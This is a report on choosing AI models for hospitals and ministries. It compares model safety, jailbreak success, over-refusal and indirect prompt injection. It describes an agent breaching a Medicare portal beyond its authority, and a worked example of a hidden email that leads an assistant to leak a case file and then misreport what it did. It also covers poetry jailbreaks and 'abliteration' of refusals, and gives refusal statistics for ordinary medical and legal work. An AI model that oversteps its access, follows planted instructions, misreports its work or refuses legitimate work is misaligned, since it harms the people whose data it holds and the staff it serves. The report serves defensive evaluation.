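*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports further OpenAI cases in October involving financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them "critical".

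The agent did harm because it was skilled enough to get around an obstacle to its legitimate task in a way that nobody had authorised. A weaker model would have been more likely to report that the data were not available. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was limited in such work mainly by its weaker capability, since it refused none of the attack-building tasks that CAISI tried.

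This limit on damage weakens as open-weight models improve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. An institution that relies on its model being too weak to carry out cyberattacks would have to reassess that assumption at every upgrade. It would also have a reason to avoid upgrades, even those that would reduce ordinary errors.

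An agent can do serious damage through incompetence, without special skill and without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to remove duplicate records, and the agent merges the records of two patients with the same name, deleting one patient's penicillin allergy. A weaker model is more likely to make this mistake, and if it has the same access as a stronger model, the result is just as bad.

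Using a weaker model limits the harm it could do by attacking other systems, but not the harm from its mistakes. Mistakes are probably the larger concern for most hospitals and ministries. A small model that only summarises text has few opportunities to break into a server, but it can make a mistake in every summary. The balance may be different for an agent that can run code and access the internet.

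Limits on access are a better protection than low ability because they reduce both kinds of harm. If the agent can propose merging two records but not carry out the merger, a clerk has a chance to notice the different birth dates. An agent without an internet connection cannot attack a foreign statistics portal. Such limits are less reliable against a highly capable agent, which may find a flaw in them like the one that let the Medicare server accept instructions from unauthorized users.

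For this reason the institution also has to monitor what its agents do. In July, before it knew of the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, advised organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, log their actions, raise alerts about unusual behaviour, and have a way to stop them (ASD, 2026). In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), security researcher Ax Sharma argues that if OpenAI could not see its own agent's intrusion as it happened, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. A hospital with a local agent needs such monitoring at least as much as OpenAI does.

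### Attackers with stronger models

Choosing a weaker model for an organization's own staff does not weaken the models that outsiders use. The agent that broke into the Australian agency's portal came from outside the agency, so the breach would have happened in the same way if the agency had run the weakest model available, or none.

Those models may be considerably better than the best open-weight ones. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker with an open-weight model is dangerous too. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so these results are a poor guide to a well-defended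 ministry, though perhaps a fair one to a neglected hospital network.

There are signs that such attacks have begun. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen advises governments on cyber defence and so has a commercial interest in their concern about it, but the UK institute also regards the threat as pressing. The institute points out that because open-weight models lag behind, defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Defenders that use only local models do not have this advantage.

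Most institutions can avoid this disadvantage by using one model to defend the network and another to write discharge letters. A hospital can have a frontier service examine its website's code without sending it any patient records. Installing updates quickly also helps, whichever model the hospital uses. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users, so the danger was greatest after a fix was published and before it was installed.

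An army or intelligence service has a harder time finding its own security weaknesses when its code and network plans are themselves secret. If it cannot show them to an outside provider, it has to search them for weaknesses with a local model, and an attacker with a frontier model may find some that it missed.

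## Refusing harmful requests

A model can also cause harm by doing what someone asks. A visitor might tell a hospital robot to ignore an alarm, or an anonymous user might ask a ministry's chatbot how to forge a permit. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and closed models have on average refused more of them than open-weight ones. How much this difference matters depends on who can give the model instructions and what the model can do in response.

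### How researchers measure refusal

A test starts with a set of requests that a model should decline. CAISI's hacking set has 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious purpose, because defenders also have legitimate reasons to do many hacking tasks. Researchers send each request unchanged, and often again inside a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model fulfils. It depends on the jailbreak as well as the model, so CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the result for the most effective jailbreak.

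Another language model usually grades the answers, because there are too many for people to read. Software that only looks for phrases of apology misses a lot. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out facts or repeating the official line, without openly refusing. Other answers look like refusals but fulfil the request. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from CTC West Point, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a test of 27 models with requests for help with terrorism. In 15% of the answers, the model warned about the request and then fulfilled it.

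A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Researchers therefore also test models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share of these that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate. For medicine, *CLINIC* (2025) uses safe clinical questions that contain words such as "kill", "overdose" or "suicide".

### The robotic health attendant study

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the control software of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices, and a list of 11 actions the robot could take, such as going to a place or picking up an object. It then received one instruction and could either send commands to the robot or refuse.

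The 270 harmful instructions fell into nine categories of 30:

- delaying an emergency response
- discriminating between patients
- physical abuse
- wrong treatment
- breaches of privacy
- damage to the hospital
- obstructing staff
- stealing supplies
- tampering with medical devices

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of them but refused three of the categories, so the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote those. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses that broke at least one principle.

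The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, and the averages for the main families were also far apart:

| Model family | Weights | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Open | 63.4% |
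| Gemma (Google) | Open | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | Open | 80.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model and the oldest OpenAI model in the study, did as badly as the worst open-weight models, with a violation rate of 93.3%. Keeping the weights private evidently doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests. Newer models, both open and closed, tended to do better.

Nakao and Takemoto separated the effects of age and size with a regression on 45 open-weight models, whose average violation rate was about 69%. A model one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) had a rate 10.5 points lower, and a model released one standard deviation later than average had a rate 13 points lower. The regression would predict about 46% for a model that was both larger and newer by these amounts, still nearly twice the median for closed models. Versions fine-tuned for medicine were no safer overall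 than the general models they came from, and adding a reminder to behave responsibly helped only a little.

The closed models' lead does not come from refusing everything. GPT-5.4 rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure, and the models refused 11.9% of these on average. Most refused fewer than 10%, and only Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, refused more than half. Across all 72 models, the violation rate was unrelated to how often a model refused harmless instructions. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that did best on harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

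The test set-up may explain part of the gap. Nakao and Takemoto ran the open-weight models themselves but reached the closed ones through their providers, whose filters may have blocked some requests. The open-weight group also included 17 Llama models, mostly built on versions from 2024, but no Kimi, GLM or OpenAI gpt-oss models. The judge came from OpenAI but rated Anthropic's models best, so favouritism probably did not decide the ranking.

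A different robot test gave nearly the opposite ranking. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,403 dangerous scenarios, such as those involving hazardous chemicals, blocked exits or disabled safety systems. GPT-5.2 carried out 9% of the unsafe instructions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 69%, the highest share. The median from the published figures was 58% for the 13 closed models and 56% for the nine open-weight ones. A hospital could therefore rank Claude models among the best or the worst choices for a robot, depending on which study it read, so it would have to test candidates on the instructions its own robot is likely to receive.

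### Jailbreaks and the choice of developer

According to NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, while US reference models answered 8%. The four US models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the result is better evidence about DeepSeek than about open weights in general.

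By July 2026 the results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests, even with the best public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters but tested the US models with their providers' safeguards switched on. The comparison is useful for a hospital choosing between a bare download and a provider's full service, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training and how much from filters.

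A model that refuses direct harmful requests can also be vulnerable to public jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but the three jailbreaks tested succeeded in 98–100% of attempts. One had circulated on social media for the previous model and worked unchanged. The tests used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so using a hosted model does not prevent jailbreaks if the provider's safeguards are weak.

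Tong and colleagues tested models on harmful requests from particular sectors, including health and government, and then repeated them with five jailbreak methods. None of the models below fulfilled any of the direct health requests. With jailbreaks, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Weights | Health | Government and public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
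| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 36.0% | 19.3% |

Each sector was probably tested with only about 30 different requests, judging by the percentages, so small differences mean little. But Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were clearly closer to the good closed models than to Llama. Both are very large, which makes them hard for most hospitals to run. Saint-Luc's Qwen3-235B scored in the middle, and Magdeburg's model comes from the Llama family, which did badly both here and in the robot study.

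Rewriting a request as a poem can work as a jailbreak. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse and sent both versions to 25 models. Three of the 25 also graded the answers, and people checked a sample. The average attack success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. The verse rate varied by developer, from 5% for Anthropic and 9% for OpenAI to 72% for DeepSeek.

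Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the developer matters more than whether a model is open or closed. Individual results support this, since the open-weight gpt-oss-120b fulfilled 9% of the requests in verse, while the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro fulfilled 67%. They also deny that closed models have any systematic advantage, which is harder to reconcile with their own figures. On average, the 13 closed models fulfilled about 33% of the requests and the 12 open-weight models fulfilled 54%. Even so, whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to how it will behave.

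For a hospital, the gpt-oss result is encouraging because gpt-oss-120b runs on fairly modest hardware. The model did less well against 20 poems the researchers wrote by hand, complying with half of them, while GPT-5 complied with 10%. A well-chosen local model can therefore remove most of the safety gap on mass-produced attacks but still be much more vulnerable than a frontier model to carefully worded ones.

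In the terrorism test, Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, ranked safest, and the main division was not between open and closed models. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so this is thin evidence about closed models as a group. Models fulfilled 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim, but 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. A model can't check such a claim, though a hospital can at least check who has logged in.

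### When refusal protects a hospital or ministry

Refusal protects an organisation least when only its trained staff use the model. A doctor who wants to know a lethal dose can look it up in a reference book. An intruder with a stolen account gains little by asking the hospital's model to write malicious software, because the intruder could download the same model and remove its refusals. A downloaded model would not, however, give the intruder access to the hospital's records and equipment. Access limits protect the records better than refusal training, because a request to summarise a patient's file looks the same whoever sends it.

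Refusal also does little to prevent the most common danger from staff use, a bad clinical decision made in good faith. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions along with false evidence, which often misled them. None of the 1,600 answers checked was a refusal, even though some questions were potentially hazardous. The questions sounded like ordinary medicine and lacked the wording that usually triggers a refusal. A hospital therefore can't treat a good refusal score as a sign that its model will stop a dangerous prescription.

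A public chatbot is different because anyone can use it, including people in distress. If someone asks a health service's chatbot about ways to end their life, the answer may harm them even though the information is available elsewhere. Few people in that state would write a jailbreak, so the model's response to plain requests matters most. Tong and colleagues found that models, including Llama 3.3 70B, almost never failed on direct requests about physical and psychological harm. In the poetry study, however, the 25 models gave unsafe answers to about 8% of prose requests about suicide and self-harm. A simple refusal is also a poor response, because a suicidal person needs a route to human help. *MedRiskEval* (2025) uses test requests written from the patient's point of view, so it is a better guide for testing such a chatbot than a set of questions about weapons.

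Jailbreaking a public chatbot matters more when it exposes the organisation that runs it. A journalist or prankster who gets a ministry's chatbot to explain tax fraud learns nothing new, but the ministry has still published the explanation under its own name.

Refusal matters most when the system can act. A hospital's robot could disconnect a patient's monitor, which a model downloaded at home could not do. The robot may receive instructions from patients and visitors as well as nurses. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, models were usually worse at refusing instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings than at refusing instructions to steal or destroy things. One instruction was to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which is a proper request from the right nurse at the right time. To refuse it correctly, the robot would have to identify the speaker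 and check whether that person had the authority to ask.

Models may also refuse less often when using tools than when answering questions. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions about hacking but none of the attack-building tasks. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. The attack-building tasks had no openly malicious purpose, which could also explain the difference. Still, a hospital that tests its model only in conversation may overestimate how safely it will behave with tools.

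Suppose a robot receives 10,000 instructions a year, of which one in a thousand is harmful. At the median violation rates, a closed model would carry out two or three of the ten harmful instructions and an open-weight model about seven. Suppose also that the closed model refuses an extra 10% of harmless instructions, as some cautious models do. That makes 999 more refusals a year. The closed model is then the better choice only if a harmful action is, on average, worse than a needless refusal by a factor of more than

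$$\frac{9{,}990 \times 0.10}{10 \times (0.728 - 0.237)} \approx 203$$

A factor of 200 is plausible for a robot that can touch life-support equipment, but refusals may well be the larger problem for one that fetches blankets. Many models avoid the trade-off, since the study found no overall link between the two rates.

Even the best of the 72 models broke the ethical principles on 17 of the 270 instructions. Nakao and Takemoto advise against treating any of them as safe for unsupervised work with patients. A locked medicine cart, or a device that accepts changes only with a nurse's badge, protects patients whichever model controls the robot.

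### Refusing legitimate work

Doctors, police officers and soldiers routinely ask about poisons, violence and weapons, so they are more likely than most users to meet needless refusals. Frontier models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four closed models, and none refused more than 0.5% of them overall. GPT-4o refused most often, rejecting 2% of questions in Zulu but none in English or German.

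In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight sets of questions soon after it returned to service in July. It refused 17% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none of these. When Fable did answer exam questions, it got 96.6% right, a score at least as high as any other model's. But it missed 215 questions that all three other models answered correctly.

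The refusals probably came from Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse more than from the model's own training. Most of the refused exam questions were about basic biology, and many responses were blocked before Fable had written anything. Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer the blocked requests, but it answered none of the 1,945 that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded. A hospital that relied on this fallback could have received empty replies. When the researchers removed the clinical role from the prompt for the refused rare-disease cases, Fable still refused 91% of them, so stating a medical purpose wasn't the problem.

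Refusal rates varied greatly with the type of question. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused only three of 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly about psychiatric medicines and from clinicians asking about patient care. A psychiatric clinic might hardly notice Fable's filters, while a children's hospital would find Fable nearly useless for diagnosing inherited metabolic diseases. The hospital cannot change the filters, so it has to wait for Anthropic to do so or use another model.

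Small local models can be just as obstructive, as Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found for criminal law in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They tested four open-weight models of about eight billion parameters, the sort a court might run to keep case files private. In one test, the models had to extract key facts from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, with and without an opening statement, adapted from a real court's prompts, that the user worked for a national supreme court.

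| Model | English, no role given | English, court role | French, no role given | French, court role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Honestly describing the user's job to Llama made it refuse more than two-thirds of the English paragraphs, although guides to using these models commonly recommend giving such context. The researchers don't know why. In the terrorism test, by contrast, claiming to be doing research made models more willing to help. Apertus, a model from a Swiss public project, refused 19.3% of the French paragraphs when told about the court but only 2.5% of the German ones, so a French-speaking clerk would get less help than a German-speaking colleague.

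The court can easily fix this by switching to Gemma or Qwen, which refused almost nothing and run on the same hardware. It only has to test the models with its own prompts, in each language its staff use. Police forces should probably do the same, since witness statements describe much the same violence as the judgments.

Low refusal rates don't guarantee useful answers on every subject. A foreign ministry that uses a Chinese model to summarise reports on Taiwan may get a fluent text that leaves out the sensitive parts. This is worse than an open refusal because officials may not notice the omission. To detect it, the ministry would have to compare the summaries with the originals, or with summaries by a model from another country.

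Armed forces have the strongest reason to want a model that doesn't refuse, and open weights let them modify a model to suppress its refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on legitimate questions of the kind soldiers ask. The researchers then took a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military work and altered its weights to suppress refusals, a technique called "abliteration". Refusals fell by 66.5 percentage points, and performance on military tasks fell by an average of 2%. The researchers regard this as a stopgap and would prefer to train a military model without safety data that teaches it to refuse.

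An army loses little by removing refusals from a model that only answers questions from vetted officers. Removing them is much riskier in a system that can send orders or control equipment, because anyone who gains access can then use it without the model refusing. In the terrorism test, two models without their safety training fulfilled 89% and 100% of the requests. An army that wants both uses could keep one copy without refusals for answering questions and another with refusals for any system that can act.

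## Resisting instructions hidden in documents and messages

A model that refuses every harmful request from its users may still carry out one that a stranger has hidden in an email. This attack, known as agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, threatens even organisations whose staff would never misuse a model, because the attacker doesn't need an account or password, only a way to place text where the model will read it.

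### How an email can take over an assistant

Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that reads incoming mail, opens case files and sends replies. A man wants to find his former wife, whose new address is in her file.

1. He emails the office an ordinary question about housing benefit. Below it, in white letters on a white background, he adds what looks like an office procedure, which requires the assistant to attach his former wife's case file to the reply.
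2. A clerk asks the assistant to answer the morning's routine questions.
3. The software combines the office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the emails into one input for the model.
4. The model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the job, opens the file and sends it.
5. The assistant reports that it has answered twelve questions about housing benefit.

The attack works because of the third step. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data as a single input, with no clear separation between them. A clerk reading the hidden paragraph would wonder why a member of the public was giving orders, but the model can use only the wording to distinguish that paragraph from its real instructions.

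Hidden instructions can make an attack hard to notice by telling the assistant to conceal information from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fake marketing email that tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but the logs are usually too long for anyone to check by hand.

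Running the model locally doesn't prevent any of this. The email arrives because the office has to accept mail from the public, and the file leaves through the office's own mail server. Hospitals are similarly exposed through referral letters, and ministries through tenders and petitions. A model on a network with no outside connection can't send a file to a stranger, but a document that staff bring in on a disk could still make it delete a record or leave something out of a summary. The risk is small only if the model reads nothing from outside, such as when it only polishes text that staff have written.

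### Public and adaptive attacks

In CAISI's first comparison, which NIST published in September 2025, agents based on the open-weight model R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI ran the weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the result applies to the model as a ministry would download it. However, "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks for a ministry.

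GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace with emails, calendar events and documents, and hid instructions in them. It tried 31 public attacks on each model in trial runs, then used the most effective one on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

This result covers only public attacks, which developers can also find and train their models to resist. Adaptive attacks, which someone develops for a particular model by trying many versions and keeping what works, can succeed much more often. In an experiment CAISI published in January 2025, the best existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases.

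CAISI therefore also tested GLM-5.2 with an automated system that kept producing new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The evidence is limited because the test covered one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, with five runs per model. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the US models had their providers' safeguards switched on, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 itself is easier to hijack than the US models.

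Open weights also make adaptive attacks easier to prepare, because an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy without anyone noticing. Practising on a closed model requires using the provider's service, and the provider may notice hundreds of failed attacks.

Keeping the model's name secret would help only a little, because attacks often work on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the collected attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a strong model and expect it to work on many weaker ones.

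Every model in the contest was vulnerable. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, since contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates count every attempt, including clumsy early ones, so a skilled attacker with a tested message would succeed more often.

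### Models that fit on local servers

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 are too large for most hospitals. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, which they ran on their own servers, along with 12 closed ones. The agents did computer work such as fixing faults and organising files, and met hidden instructions in the files and program output they read. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

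| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 29.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Open | 10.4 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 13.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open | 25.7 | 67.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 8.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 26.3 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 41.9 | 92.5 |

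The open-weight models averaged 20% and the closed ones 21%, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose very low rate came from runs that stopped early at a cost limit. Several of the closed models are old or small, so the best closed models may still be better. But general ability isn't a safe basis for choosing a model. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, but it often treated hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out too.

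Every model faced the same attacks, so an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often. Success rates also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. When the researchers repeated successful attacks in two commercial agent programs with the same model, only 22% still worked. Adding a warning about hidden instructions to the agent's own prompt was another easy improvement. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 58% to 14%, whereas two ready-made filters left it at about 44%.

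The open-weight gpt-oss-120b is a more likely choice for a well-equipped hospital. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested it with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents. On tasks involving a computer's file system, hidden instructions succeeded in 32.8% of cases and harmful requests from the user in 70.0%. Across all 14 areas of work in the study, the figures were 28.5% and 46.5%. The results for hidden instructions, again in per cent, look different in medical work:

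| Model | Agent framework | Attacks that succeeded, all areas | Attacks that succeeded, medical | Normal tasks completed, all areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | OpenAI Agents SDK | 28.5 | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0 | 37.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | OpenClaw | 41.7 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 17.7 | 19.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 25.2 | 51.7 | 80.8 |
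| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 55.7 | 49.1 | 87.0 |

The overall attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b is low mainly because the model was bad at the tasks. It completed only 4% of normal tasks with customer records, and an agent that can't find the right record for its user often can't find it for an attacker either. Poor performance didn't protect it in medicine, where it completed 36% of its users' tasks but 62% of the attackers'. The two open-weight models had the highest attack success rates in medicine of any in the study, which is a bad sign for hospitals that want to run agents locally.

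The comparison is not entirely even, because Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 and reused them unchanged. The attacks may therefore work better against OpenAI's models than against others. Some also involved tampering with descriptions of the agent's tools or with add-on instructions called skills, which a stranger can't do by email. Against GPT-5.4, attacks through skills succeeded 83% of the time, while attacks through ordinary content such as messages and web pages succeeded 22% of the time. An office should therefore be at least as careful about the add-ons it installs as about its mail.

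Results for the smallest models are easy to misread. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tried 94 malicious prompts on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against Qwen3 1.7B and 63% against Gemma 3 1B, but never against six of the others, including Qwen3 4B. But the researchers gave the models the prompts directly, without documents or tools, so this was closer to a jailbreak test. Some of the perfect scores also came partly from empty replies. Qwen3 4B had a 10% hijacking rate in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, so its zero here doesn't mean it is protected against hijacking.

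### How often attacks on frontier models succeed

Buying the best closed model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, found from developers' own figures that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling slightly.

How well a model resists hidden instructions depends greatly on what the agent does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts to plant such instructions failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

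Progress was fast after that. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, reports that single attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time in the same kind of computer work. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a hijacking test run by the security company Gray Swan.

In the April results, safeguards outside the model's weights cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80% to 7% when it used a web browser. An institution that downloaded a comparable open-weight model would start with a rate of roughly 80% and have to build its own safeguards. Mythos Preview's rate was below 1% even without safeguards.

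Open-weight models will not necessarily reach that level after the usual delay of some months. In the hijacking contest, resistance was only weakly related to scores on difficult science questions, and the relationship could have been due to chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. A ministry should therefore look for hijacking tests of the specific model it wants to use.

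Other frontier developers still report difficulties. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resists malicious instructions well in the chat but less well when they come through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company had already warned such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon.

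### Attacks in a year of incoming mail

Suppose the benefits office receives 20,000 external documents a month and one in 10,000 contains an attack. If attacks on its local model succeed 20% of the time, the number of incidents per month is

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.20 = 0.4$$

or about five a year. With a frontier model and a success rate of 2%, there would be one about every two years.

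The share of documents with attacks is a guess. The 20% is about the average for the local models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, and the 2% is within the range from the contest. The tenfold gap between the two models is close to what CAISI found for DeepSeek, but it may overstate the frontier model's advantage, since Nguyen and colleagues found almost no gap on average.

The number of incidents also says little about the harm. Suppose half of the attacks try to send files out, a fifth try to delete records, and the rest try to make the assistant mislead the clerk. The office could take away the assistant's ability to send or delete anything, which would give these numbers of successful attacks per year:

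| Arrangement | Files sent out | Records deleted | Clerk misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model that can send and delete | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Frontier model that can send and delete | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Local model that can do neither | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Frontier model that can do neither | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The restricted local model would have about three times as many incidents as the unrestricted frontier model, but none of them would leak or destroy a file. Most offices would probably prefer that, since they can't retrieve a file once it has been sent to a stranger. Attackers might shift to the attacks that are still possible. If all of them tried to mislead the clerk, the local model would pass on misleading information about five times a year, and the clerk could catch some of these cases by reading the original email.

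A low success rate is also less reassuring if one attacker keeps trying. If someone sent the frontier model 100 different messages, each with an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

This is probably too high, because attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each in its 2025 experiment, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of each kind would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks seem to fail however often they are repeated. Still, the frontier model protects the office better against an occasional attack than against a persistent one.

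Limiting what an agent can do works better against persistent attackers because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a secret and showed them web pages designed to extract it. Plainly worded attacks never worked on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but some that presented the secret as a routine technical field worked every time. When the software let the agent send data only to destinations on an approved list, no attack succeeded, because nothing on the page could change the list.

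A benefits office can't rely on such a list alone, because it has to write to the public. The man looking for his former wife is entitled to a reply, so his address would be an approved destination. Rahman and Kim also reduced the attack success rate to zero by splitting the agent in two, so that the part exposed to outside text had no access to the secret. The agent still completed 90% of its normal work. The office could also let the assistant draft replies but not send them, but then the clerk would have to notice that someone else's file was attached.

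## What fine-tuning does to safety training

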